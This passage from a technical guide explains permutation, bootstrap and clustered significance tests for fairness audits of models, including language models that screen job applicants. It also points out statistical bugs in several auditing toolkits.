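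Each shuffle must draw the labels without replacement, so that every record appears exactly once. The open textbook chapter *How to Sample from the Pooled Data* distinguishes this from bootstrapping the pooled data, where some records appear several times and others not at all. If the user requests at least as many shuffles as there are possible assignments, SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, goes through all the assignments instead of sampling them. For the 16 applicants, the user would need to request at least 12,870 shuffles.

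"At least as extreme" includes ties, which are common when the statistic comes from small counts. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a test with 5,000 shuffles that counts only strictly larger differences. Excluding ties in this way would lower the one-sided p-value for the 16 applicants from 0.066 to 0.005. Exact ties are rarer in a large test set, so excluding them has little effect on the p-value.

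The number of shuffles limits the precision of the estimated p-value. If the p-value over all possible assignments is 0.05, an estimate from 100 shuffles has a standard error of 0.022, so one run may give 0.03 and the next 0.07. With 10,000 shuffles, the standard error is 0.002.

The test statistic also has to change when the labels are shuffled. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, gives an agent matched sets of profiles and shuffles the labels within each set. Shuffling within a set never changes the benchmark's obvious disparity measure, so the p-value is always 1. The benchmark's software blocks that test and instead uses the range of the groups' average scores.

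If the two groups have identical distributions, the real labelling is one of many equally likely labellings. Its statistic then has a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%, whatever the sample size and however skewed the data. This argument requires the strong null hypothesis that all observations come from the same distribution, which is how SciPy's documentation states the null hypothesis.

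Some auditors do want to test whether two groups' prediction errors are distributed differently in any way. For this, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) holds each person's error fixed, shuffles the group labels, and adds up the squared distances between curves that describe the two groups' errors. In simulations for *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a t-test often found a significant difference where a permutation test did not. With accuracy as the metric, the permutation test rejected a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as intended. The paper adds that the right null hypothesis depends on what the user wants to know.

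### Why a plain shuffle can reject too often

Most auditors want to test the weak null hypothesis, which allows the groups to differ in everything but the chosen metric. Shuffling removes those differences because each shuffled group is a mixture of the two real ones.

The effect is easiest to see with averages. Suppose an auditor compares the average prediction error in two groups of sizes n_A and n_B, and the errors have variances σ_A² and σ_B². Over repeated test sets, the difference between the averages has variance

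σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

After a shuffle, both groups come from the mixture. If the population averages are equal, the mixture has variance (n_A σ_A² + n_B σ_B²)/(n_A + n_B). Multiplying by (1/n_A + 1/n_B) gives the variance of the shuffled difference:

σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A

Shuffling divides each group's variance by the size of the other group. Chung and Romano (2013) note in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that this gives the same total as dividing each variance by its own group's size only if the groups have the same size or the same variance.

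Suppose group A has 100 people and a variance of 4, and group B has 900 people and a variance of 1. The true variance of the difference is 0.041, but the shuffled differences have a variance of only 0.014. A test at the 0.05 level would reject a true null hypothesis about 25% of the time. If the smaller group had the smaller variance, the test would reject a true null only 0.1% of the time and would miss many real disparities.

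*Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of such tests, shows the problem in earnings data. The review took the log earnings of 29,140 men and 21,602 women from a US survey and shifted each group's average to zero, so that the null hypothesis was true. It then drew 2,000 samples of 100 people for each mix of men and women. The plain permutation test rejected the null hypothesis too often. It did so even more often after the review cut the women's variance to a third, which made it differ more from the men's variance.

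Equal group sizes solve the problem for averages. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026), a paper on paired experiments, relies on this for people whose partners have dropped out. These people are split equally between the treated and untreated groups, so a plain shuffle of their labels is valid in large samples even under the weak null hypothesis.

### The case of false negative rates

For error rates, equal group sizes are not enough, because the denominator is the number of positive cases rather than the number of people. Let both groups have the same false negative rate f, so that the weak null hypothesis is true. Group A has m_A positive cases and group B has m_B, for a total of M. The true variance of the difference between the observed rates is

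f(1 − f)(1/m_A + 1/m_B) = f(1 − f) × M/(m_A m_B)

A shuffle spreads the positive cases over the groups in proportion to group size. With N people in all, group A receives about M n_A/N of the positives and group B about M n_B/N. The variance of the shuffled difference is therefore about

f(1 − f) × N²/(M n_A n_B)

These are the two variances that DiCiccio and colleagues derive, rewritten in counts. Let g be group A's share of the people and s its share of the positive cases. Dividing the shuffled variance by the true one leaves

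s(1 − s) / (g(1 − g))

The false negative rate itself cancels. If the positive cases are split between the groups more unevenly than the people are, the ratio is below 1, the shuffled distribution is too narrow, and the test rejects too often. If they are split more evenly, it rejects too seldom. The normal approximation gives these rejection rates for a plain shuffle at the 0.05 level:

| Test set | A's share of people | A's share of positives | Shuffled / true standard deviation | True null rejected |
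|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring model | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 5.2% |
| COMPAS, Black defendants as A | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 5.9% |
| Simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 11.7% |
| Minority with few positives | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 36% |
| Minority with many positives | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.53 | 0.3% |

The third row is the simulation described earlier, with about 160 positive cases in one group of 200 and 40 in the other. The plain shuffle's rejection rate there was 12.2% over 10,000 simulated test sets, close to the formula's 11.7%. The first two rows show that a plain shuffle does little harm when the groups have similar shares of positive cases.

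### Studentising the statistic

The auditor can fix this by studentising the difference, which means dividing it by its standard error, and re-estimating that standard error in every shuffle. The standard error has the same formula for false negative rates as for true positive rates. In the simulation, it is about 0.053 in the real data and 0.042 in the shuffled data, where each group has about 100 positive cases. After the division, both sets of statistics have a standard deviation of about 1, so the auditor can compare them.

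Suppose the observed difference is 0.09. A plain shuffle compares it with a spread of 0.042, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The studentised test divides it by its estimated standard error, 0.053, which gives a statistic of roughly 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.09. Studentising lowered the rejection rate in the simulation to 4.9% in the same way.

An easy mistake in code is to divide every shuffled difference by the standard error from the real data. This leaves the p-value unchanged because it scales the real and shuffled statistics by the same factor.

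Chung and Romano prove that the studentised permutation test works for a wide class of statistics, including averages and medians. The test is exact at any sample size if the two groups have identical distributions. If only the tested quantity is equal, the rejection rate approaches the significance level as the samples grow. The test suits an audit because the auditor seldom knows in advance whether the groups differ in other respects.

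The samples may need to be quite large before the theorem's result is a good approximation. Chung and Romano compared the medians of two normal distributions with different variances, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. With samples of 13 and 21, the studentised test rejected a true null hypothesis 14.6% of the time, hardly better than the plain test's 15.2%. With 101 in each sample, the studentised test's rate fell to 6.2%, while the plain test's was 23.1%. With 401 in each, the rates were 5.3% and 22.5%. Medians are harder to studentise than rates, but an auditor with a dozen positive cases in one group still shouldn't rely on the theorem. Small counts can also make the statistic undefined. If neither shuffled group contains a false negative, the statistic is zero divided by zero, and the code needs a rule for that case.

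The AUC has the same weakness, because shuffling the group labels changes each group's mix of positive and negative cases. The same repair works here. DiCiccio and colleagues show that dividing the difference in AUC by a standard error from DeLong's method makes the permutation test valid in large samples.

For a metric with no variance formula, their Algorithm 1 estimates the variance by bootstrap inside every shuffle. With 10,000 shuffles and 200 resamples per shuffle, an auditor has to compute the metric two million times. Chung and Romano note that the test remains exact with a bootstrap standard error when the distributions are identical.

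The last step of Algorithm 1, as printed, does not compute a p-value. It counts the shuffles whose statistic is below the observed one and does not divide by the number of shuffles, so the result may run into the thousands. Dividing would give roughly one minus the one-sided p-value, so a large disparity in favour of group A would produce a value near 1. The algorithm also passes group A's shuffled data to the statistic twice, when the second argument should be group B's. These look like slips in the write-up, and they don't affect the theorems. The correct final step is to count the shuffles at least as extreme as the real data and divide by the total number of shuffles.

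### Shuffling within an outcome class

Another fix is to shuffle the labels only among the positive cases when testing false negative rates, and only among the negative cases when testing false positive rates. In the simulation, the groups would then keep their 160 and 40 positive cases in every shuffle, and the variance would be correct without studentising.

This test is exact under the intermediate null hypothesis described earlier, which requires the positive cases of both groups to have the same distribution of features, not just equal error rates. For a single error rate, the extra assumption makes no difference because a decision has only two possible values, as with selection rates. The test is then Fisher's exact test on the positive cases alone. An auditor can test the positive predictive value in the same way by shuffling labels among the people the model selected.

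With scores, the assumption does matter. Qualified applicants in two groups may have the same average score, but one group's scores may be much more spread out. If the groups also differ in size, the shuffle again produces the wrong variance, and the auditor needs to studentise as well. A test of AUC has the same problem.

### The comparison with FairTest

FairTest, the bug-finding tool by Tramèr and colleagues, used a permutation test without studentising. DiCiccio and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated data sets of 2,000 records each. The protected attribute x was spread evenly between almost 0 and 1, as a rescaled age might be, and the model's errors were normal random numbers divided by x². The errors were therefore uncorrelated with x but far more variable at low values of x.

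At the 0.05 level, FairTest's method reported a correlation in 75.1% of the data sets and the studentised test in 4.3%. Nearly all the largest errors belong to people with x close to 0. Because those people are at one end of the attribute's range, their errors strongly raise or lower the observed correlation. Shuffling reassigns the same errors to people with ordinary values of x, where they affect the correlation less, so the shuffled correlations are too small to compare with the observed one.

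In another simulation, the attribute had a minimum of 1 and a long upper tail. It was again related to the spread of the errors, so a test of independence should have rejected more often than 5% of the time. FairTest's method rejected in 1.0% of data sets. The people with extreme attribute values now had the smallest errors, and shuffling gave them larger ones, which made the null distribution too wide. The studentised test rejected in 5.0%, which is no better than chance. DiCiccio and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to using correlation as the statistic.

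The 75% figure applies to one metric under extreme conditions. In that simulation, the errors of people with x = 0.01 have a standard deviation 10,000 times that of people with x = 1. In the FairTest documentation, Tramèr and colleagues list Pearson correlation as the metric for ordered attributes such as age. For two groups and a yes-or-no output, FairTest uses the difference or ratio of the rates, for which a plain shuffle is valid.

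### Power and computing time

Recent papers criticize permutation tests for two reasons, one of which is low power. *FairTree* (2026) presents a method for finding subgroups where a model performs badly. It compares a permutation test with a fluctuation test, which is a large-sample test for systematic changes in the model's loss across groups. In simulations with 1,000 data sets per condition, the permutation test had almost no power to detect moderate disparities that the fluctuation test often found.

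Chung and Romano show that, in large samples, a studentised permutation test has the same power as the usual formula-based test with the same statistic against disparities small enough to be hard to detect. If a permutation test does much worse, the fault probably lies in that version of the test, and the auditor should first check the statistic and how the software shuffles.

The other complaint is computing time. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) argues that permutation tests such as DiCiccio and colleagues' scale poorly, and develops an alternative that measures how far the data are from the nearest distribution that counts as fair. The objection is serious when every shuffle needs its own bootstrap, but it is weak for rates, because an auditor can skip the shuffling and draw the counts directly from the distribution that Fisher's test uses,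 extended to more than two categories. Ten thousand draws take less than a second, whatever the size of the test set.

### The bootstrap

A bootstrap test resamples each group separately, with replacement, which preserves the differences between them. In the "basic" version that DiCiccio and colleagues tried, the auditor draws 200 records from the 200 in group A, does the same for group B, computes the disparity T*, and subtracts the observed disparity T. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of T* − T that is centred near zero and is used as the null distribution. The p-value is the share of resamples in which T* − T is at least as far from zero as T.

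In the simulation with 80% and 20% positive cases, this test rejected in 10.8% of data sets, only slightly better than the plain shuffle. A likely reason is the small number of errors in group B, which has about 40 positive cases and on average 4 false negatives. In about 8% of test sets, it has at most one. Resampling those 40 people then produces very little variation, so the test underestimates the uncertainty in group B's low false negative rate. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the studentised permutation test over this one.

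The bootstrap is not exact in small samples, even when the groups are identical. For the 16 applicants, the bootstrap standard deviation of the difference is about 0.22. Using it in a normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.02, which is further from 0.077 than the pooled formula's 0.046. The bootstrap is more useful for confidence intervals, which don't require a null distribution, and for standard errors inside a studentised test.

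### How toolkits code the step

FairLens, a Python library for measuring bias in data, shuffles the pooled values of two groups and recomputes whatever statistic the user supplies, including a studentised one. The function takes one column of values per group, so an auditor testing false negative rates would pass in only the decisions for the positive cases, which keeps the shuffle within that outcome class. The default of 100 shuffles is too low for a decision near the threshold. The library calculates the p-value as b/m rather than (b + 1)/(m + 1).

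The library's bootstrap is riskier. The FairLens user guide, *Significance Tests*, offers both bootstrapping and permutation as ways to get a p-value, but the bootstrap function returns the resampled disparities without subtracting the observed one, so they are centred on the observed disparity. If a user passes them to the p-value function, which is meant for samples from the null distribution, about half will be at least as large as the observed value. The two-sided p-value will then be near 0.5 for any clear disparity. By default, the bootstrap function also resamples both groups at the size of the smaller one, which exaggerates the larger group's sampling error.

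equiboots takes the bootstrapped disparities and reports the share that fall below zero, or one minus that share if it is very close to 1. A two-sided test should double the smaller tail. The code doubles it only if the user's setting is spelled "two-tailed", while another function accepts only "two_tailed" and stops with an error otherwise. No permitted setting reaches the doubling, so with 5,000 or more resamples a two-sided p-value of 0.06 appears as 0.03. At first this does not affect the verdict, which depends on whether the confidence interval includes zero. If the user asks for a correction for multiple tests, however, the package replaces that verdict with one based on the halved p-values. With fewer than 5,000 resamples, it uses a normal approximation and doubles correctly.

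The OECD's *JobFair* catalogue entry describes a framework for measuring gender bias in language models that score job applicants. Its permutation test compares the observed difference between men and women with the differences from 100,000 random permutations. A script from the auditing company Holistic AI follows this design and, on every pass, pools the two groups' values, shuffles them and splits them again. It also counts the observed statistic as one of the permutations, as the 1s added in step 5 do. It does not studentise the statistic, which matters little for averages here because the groups are the same size. However, the scores belong to matched versions of the same résumés, and a pooled shuffle ignores the matching.

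The script's test of variances has a more serious fault, because its result depends on which group the user enters first. The statistic is the first group's variance divided by the second's, and the script counts the shuffles in which this ratio is at least as large as the observed one. If the first group has the larger variance, the p-value is small, as it should be, but if it has the smaller variance, nearly every shuffle counts and the p-value is close to 1. Using the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio would fix this, because swapping the groups doesn't change that value.

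## When the observations are not independent

Every standard error formula so far divides by a number of people, such as the 1,000 applicants in each group or the 400 and 300 who were qualified. The formulas assume that each person adds independent information about the model. Software uses the number of rows instead, and a file can have many more rows than people. One applicant may have applied for five jobs, or an auditor may have submitted the same résumé to a language model 100 times. Treating such rows as independent people usually makes both the standard error and the p-value too small.

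### Copied records

The simplest case is a database error that copies each of the hiring model's 2,000 records, so that every record appears c times. The selection rates remain 0.30 and 0.25, because the copies multiply selected and unselected applicants alike, and the disparity is still 0.05. But the group sizes in the standard error become c × n_A and c × n_B:

√( p(1 − p)(1/(c n_A) + 1/(c n_B)) ) = √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ) / √c

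The same disparity divided by a standard error √c times smaller gives a z that is √c times larger.

| Times each record appears | z | p-value | Fair models that fail at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 4 | 5.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 33% |
| 10 | 7.92 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 54% |
| 100 | 25.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹³⁸ | 84% |

The last column is for models that select both groups at the same rate in the population. Such a model fails whenever the absolute value of its z without copies exceeds 1.96/√c. When each record appears four times, that threshold is 0.98 instead of 1.96.

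A permutation test does not correct for duplicate rows, because it shuffles each copy separately. Copies of one applicant end up in both groups, and the spread of the shuffled differences is too small, to the same degree as the formula's standard error. A bootstrap that resamples rows has the same problem. The auditor should look for duplicates by applicant number rather than by content, because two real applicants can have identical entries.

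### Several decisions about one person

Rows about the same person usually resemble each other without being identical. If each person contributes about m rows, and the correlation between two rows from the same person is ρ, then N rows are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, apply this to 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people. With 20 recordings each and a correlation of 0.60, the 600 rows are worth about 48. A correlation of 0 would make them worth all 600, and a correlation of 1, which is the case of exact copies, would make them worth 30.

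Suppose the hiring model's 1,000 decisions in each group had come from 200 people who each applied for five jobs. With the same correlation of 0.60, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.60 = 3.4. The z of 2.50 falls to 2.50/√3.4 = 1.36, and the p-value rises from 0.012 to 0.17.

The relevant correlation is between the model's decisions about the same person, or between its errors if the audit compares error rates. It can be much lower than the correlation between the person's data. Baygin and colleagues constructed another example in which a model classified 20 recordings from each of 30 people with an average accuracy of 71%. Accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced 10.1 points if all the recordings had been independent, so the correlation between errors was only about 0.01, and the 600 recordings were equivalent to more than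 500 independent ones. An auditor can't know this in advance. Because the correlation is rarely known precisely, Baygin and colleagues advise using the number of people as the sample size.

The right unit of analysis also depends on the claim. In one example, 600 examinations came from three medical centres, and a model's accuracy on them was 89%, 80% and 61% when each centre in turn was left out of training. The patients are the units for a claim about new patients at these centres, but a claim about a fourth centre has to treat the centres as the units, which gives a sample size of three.

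Repeated records cause a different problem when some of a person's rows are in the training data and others are in the test set. The model can then identify the person, which changes the measured rates as well as their standard errors. In the constructed brain-wave example, accuracy was 97% when each person's recordings were spread over both sets and 71% on new people. If one group has more repeat records than the other, this overlap can create or hide a disparity, and adjusting the standard errors does not correct it. The auditor has to keep all of a person's records on the same side of the split.

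### Folds that share training data

Auditors with little data often use cross-validation instead of setting aside one test set. They divide the records into K parts, called folds, and test each fold with a model trained on all the others. With ten folds, this produces ten disparities. A t-test across folds then divides their average by their standard deviation over √10, which treats the ten disparities as independent.

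The ten results from ten-fold cross-validation are not independent. Any two of the training sets share eight of their nine folds, and the records that test one model help train the other nine. A few unusual applicants can therefore shift all ten results in the same direction, and the spread among the results does not reveal that shift.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, set out the consequences for an average prediction error. Let a₁ be the variance of the error on one record, a₂ the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two errors in different folds. With n records, the variance of the average error is

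a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

The usual formula keeps only the first term. With 90 records and ten folds, the three weights are 1/90, 8/90 and 81/90, so even a small a₃ can matter more than a₁. Bates and colleagues simulated a case of this size with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The usual variance estimate was 2.65 times too small, which made the confidence intervals about 1.6 times too narrow. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. A test at the 0.05 level that underestimated the variance by the same factor would reject a true null hypothesis in about 23% of samples. The effect is often smaller than in this example, which has far more features than records.

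Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance from a single run is unbiased for every distribution of data. The true average error is unknown, and products of pairs of observed errors can be used to estimate a₁, a₂ and a₃ only with the square of that average added to each. A run in which all the errors happened to be high together therefore looks the same as a run of a model with a higher true error.

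The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that intervals and tests are valid in large samples if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training record hardly changes the model's losses. Bates and colleagues point out that this condition may not hold in small samples with many features. They propose nested cross-validation, which estimates the variance from many further splits and gave approximately correct coverage in many of their examples.

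### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

A simpler and more common remedy is a correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio published in 2003. For R differences with mean d̄ and standard deviation s, from splits with n_test test records and n_train training records, the corrected statistic is

t = d̄ / ( s × √(1/R + n_test/n_train) )

with R − 1 degrees of freedom. The ordinary t-test has only 1/R under the root.

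Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 differences from ten-fold cross-validation, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. Their differences are between two algorithms, but the arithmetic is the same for two groups of people. The ordinary test gives

t = 0.025 / (0.040 × √(1/50)) = 4.42

and a p-value of 0.000055. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test set is one-ninth the size of its training set, so the corrected test gives

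t = 0.025 / (0.040 × √(1/50 + 1/9)) = 1.73

and a p-value of 0.091.

The auditor can produce more differences by dividing the same records into new folds. With 5,000 differences with the same mean and standard deviation, the ordinary t would be 44, even though the auditor would have no data on additional people. The corrected t could never exceed 1.88, however many differences the auditor produced. One published audit of recidivism predictions reached its p-value of zero with results from 250 folds.

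In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran five-fold cross-validation on half the records of each data set and checked whether the 95% interval for AUC contained the AUC measured on the other half. Across 1,833 data sets and three learning algorithms, the usual interval contained that value 55% of the time, and a version using the t distribution contained it 70% of the time. In a second comparison on 1,761 data sets, coverage was about 76% with the Nadeau–Bengio correction and 87% with an interval that used the standard deviation across folds without dividing it by √K.

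These figures make the intervals look worse than they are, because the AUC on the other half is also an estimate. If the two estimates are equally precise, their difference has twice the variance of either, so even a perfect 95% interval would contain the second estimate only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, the corrected intervals are somewhat too narrow, the undivided ones are slightly too wide, and the usual ones are still far too narrow.

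Roth also repeated the whole cross-validation on bootstrap samples. For decision trees, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 22% of the time, which Roth attributes to the instability of trees. Duplicate records in the bootstrap samples probably contribute too. If copies of a record land in both a training fold and a test fold, a tree that has memorised the record will score too well.

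The correction in effect assumes that the correlation between two results equals the test set's share of the records, which is 1/K in K-fold cross-validation. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (He and Yan, 2026) examines a case where this assumption is wrong. Researchers often train a model on all but one fold of data from a randomised experiment to rank people by how much a treatment should help them, then test on the remaining fold whether highly ranked people benefit more. If the treatment helps everyone equally, the ranking is pure noise, and each fold's noise helps determine the rankings for the others.

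In a version with one feature, the correlation between folds is about 0.15 with five folds and about 0.04 with 50, but the correction assumes 0.20 and 0.02. At the 0.05 level, the corrected test therefore rejected a true null hypothesis in 3.7% of simulations with five folds, 5.3% with ten, 9.3% with 20 and 12.1% with 50. Knowing the exact variance would not fix this, because the null distribution is not normal here. He and Yan instead simulate the null distribution, including the step that chooses the ranking, and their test rejected about 5% of the time at every number of folds.

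These rejection rates don't apply directly to a comparison between two fixed groups, such as women and men. But an auditor who searches some folds for a disadvantaged subgroup and tests it on another is in much the same position as He and Yan's researchers.

If the audit concerns one deployed model, a separate test set avoids the dependence that cross-validation creates. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on similar data better than it estimates the error of the particular model. It is therefore better suited to auditing a training procedure than a single model.

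### Repeated queries to a language model

An auditor can query a language model as often as the budget allows, so audits often have tens of thousands of rows based on a much smaller set of résumés or prompts. At temperature zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the answers, asking the same question 100 times is the same as copying a record 100 times. At higher temperatures the answers vary, so repeated queries add some information, but only a limited amount.

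Take 40 résumé templates, each with a male and a female version. The model's true gap between the versions varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the randomness of its answers adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 each time the auditor queries both versions. If the auditor does this r times for each template, the average gap has a standard error of

√( 0.10²/40 + 0.60²/(40r) )

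With 100 rounds, the standard error is 0.018. An observed gap of 0.03 gives a t-statistic of 1.63 and a p-value of 0.11. An auditor who treated the 4,000 rows as independent would use a standard error of 0.0096 and report a p-value of 0.002. More queries shrink only the second term, so the correct standard error can't fall below 0.016 without more templates.

The first term can be left out only if the claim is about these 40 templates and no others. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 framework for psychological research on language models, makes a similar distinction. Answers to one prompt in fresh conversations may be independent draws from that model's output, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around distinct prompts,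 or around model runs treated as clusters, rather than the number of answers. (A cluster is a set of rows that may be related, such as all the rows about one person or from one template.)

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show how much the choice of unit can matter. They asked 14 language models whether to advance fictitious applicants for 6,006 real job postings. For each posting they made four pairs of profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or white name, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. For gender, they compared 48,048 pairs. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the two profiles received different decisions. If b pairs favoured one group and c pairs the other, the statistic is

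χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

with one degree of freedom. They then repeated the analysis with one average difference per job posting. The table adds what an auditor would get by ignoring the pairs and applying the two-proportion z-test to all the profiles.

| Model and comparison | Gap in percentage points | p-value, separate profiles | p-value, pairs | p-value, job postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
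| GPT-3.5-turbo, white minus Black | 2.12 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B, white minus Black | −0.67 | 0.14 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | below 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B, men minus women | −0.18 | 0.57 | 0.009 | 0.023 |

Dependence between the two profiles in a pair makes the z-test too conservative. Both profiles share the same job and qualifications, so most of what helps one succeed also helps the other, and cancels out when their outcomes are subtracted. Gemma favoured the Black-named profile in 354 pairs and the white-named one in 193, a clear imbalance that disappears when the 48,048 decisions are treated as separate. The pooled shuffle in Holistic AI's script is also too conservative for paired profiles.

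Accounting for dependence between pairs for the same posting usually raises p-values, and here it raised the one for Gemma's gender gap from 0.009 to 0.023. It changed little else, and Gao and colleagues report that every result with a p-value below 0.001 stayed below that threshold. Their analysis doesn't account for dependence between pairs that share a name, which arises because the names come from fixed lists and recur across postings. For a claim about Black and white names in general, the names are also a sample, which is much smaller than the sample of postings.

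*Beyond the Name*, a September 2026 audit, has 41,717 paired comparisons from 620 résumés and nine models, so each résumé appears about 135 times. The audit found that forcing a model to choose one of two résumés produced a spurious selection-rate ratio of 0.39, because of the answer format and the order of presentation. More comparisons would only have made this ratio look more significant. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) dealt with order by showing each pair of CVs to 22 models twice, with the male and female names swapped. The two presentations are not independent observations, so an auditor should combine them into one value per pair.

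### Tests that count clusters

The simplest remedy is to reduce each cluster to one value. For people with several decisions each, the auditor computes each person's selection rate and compares the two groups' rates with a t-test. For résumé templates, the auditor averages the male–female difference over all queries to a template, then divides the mean of these differences by its standard error, s/√G, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and G is the number of templates. Averaging by person gives every person equal weight, whereas the original selection rate gives every decision equal weight. If people who apply often are selected less often, the per-person and per-decision disparities differ, and the auditor should choose between them before testing.

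A clustered standard error keeps the original rates and changes only the denominator of z. Let y be 1 for a selected row and 0 for any other. For each cluster g, the auditor computes

w_g = Σ(y − p_A)/n_A − Σ(y − p_B)/n_B

where the first sum covers the cluster's rows in group A, the second its rows in group B, and n_A and n_B count rows. The standard error of the disparity is √(Σ w_g²). Rows from one person that deviate in the same direction add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. In a matched pair, deviations that the two profiles share cancel, which makes it smaller. If someone copies every record c times, each sum and each row count grows by the same factor, so w_g and the standard error don't change.

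Regression software usually offers this. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random baseline. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit in a Japanese context, uses one and queries each condition only once, at temperature zero. A bootstrap can also resample whole clusters, as Gao and colleagues did with job postings.

A permutation test also has to move whole clusters. If each person belongs to one group, the auditor shuffles the labels among people, giving all of a person's rows the same new label. If people contribute different numbers of rows, the auditor should also divide the disparity by its clustered standard error, recomputing both in every shuffle. If each template has both a male and a female version, the auditor instead swaps the two labels within each template with probability one half, applying the same decision to all queries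 to that template.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Having few clusters also limits a permutation test. Five templates allow only 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.06. An audit with five templates therefore can't reach the 0.05 level with this test, even with a million queries. With ten templates, there are 1,024 ways to swap the labels, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.002.

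## How software comes to print a p-value of zero

A correctly computed permutation p-value is never exactly 0, however large the test set, because the real labelling is always one of the possible labellings. Software prints 0 because of how it counts, rounds, subtracts or stores numbers. The correct p-value may be 0.05 or 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the test statistic and sample size are usually enough to identify the cause.

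### Too few permutations

Many programs report a permutation p-value as b/m, the share of the m shuffles that are at least as extreme as the real data. This is 0 if no shuffle is that extreme, which can happen even when the evidence is quite weak. The exact p-value for the hiring model is 0.014, so the probability that none of 100 shuffles matches or exceeds the observed gap is 0.986¹⁰⁰ = 0.24. FairLens reports b/m from 100 shuffles by default, so it would print 0 for this model in about a quarter of runs.

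Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out how often b takes each value when there is no disparity. Let p be the tail probability, meaning the share of all possible shuffles that are at least as extreme as the real data. If the null hypothesis is true and the statistic is continuous, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given p, each random shuffle has probability p of being counted, so b has a binomial distribution. Averaging over p gives

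P(b = k) = ∫₀¹ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ dp = 1/(m + 1)

for every k from 0 to m. In other words, the real statistic is equally likely to hold any rank among the m + 1 statistics, so it comes out on top once in m + 1 tests. The p-value is the probability of a count as low as b or lower, which is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 1,000 shuffles, a printed 0 should therefore read 0.001.

The correction gives a valid p-value, but the tail probability remains uncertain. If the tail probability is p, the chance that none of m shuffles produces a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m. If 1,000 shuffles produce no such statistic, the tail probability could still be about 0.003.

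| Shuffles | P-value to report instead of 0 | 95% upper bound on the tail probability | True nulls rejected by b/m at 0.05 | True nulls rejected by b/m at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 5.0% | 0.11% |

The last two columns come from Phipson and Smyth's formula for the error rate at level α, (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. A simulation by permaverse, a project that develops R packages for permutation tests, gave similar results. In 10,000 comparisons of two identical groups of five, with 20 shuffles each, b/m rejected the true null hypothesis 8.8% of the time at the 0.05 level, and the corrected p-value 4.3% of the time.

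The error hardly matters for one test at the 0.05 level with 1,000 shuffles, but it matters a great deal when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30,000/1,001 ≈ 30 of them will have a p-value of exactly 0. Corrections for many tests typically multiply each p-value by some number, which leaves a p-value of 0 unchanged, so these 30 false findings remain significant after any such correction.

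Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof, which treats shuffles as fresh data sets drawn under the null hypothesis, although they all rearrange the same data. The corrected p-value is still valid if the permitted shuffles form a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that performing two in a row gives another permitted shuffle, and so does undoing one. Plain shuffles meet this condition, as do shuffles within an outcome class. "Balanced" shuffles, which fill each new group with equal numbers from the two real groups, do not meet it and lead to too many false rejections.

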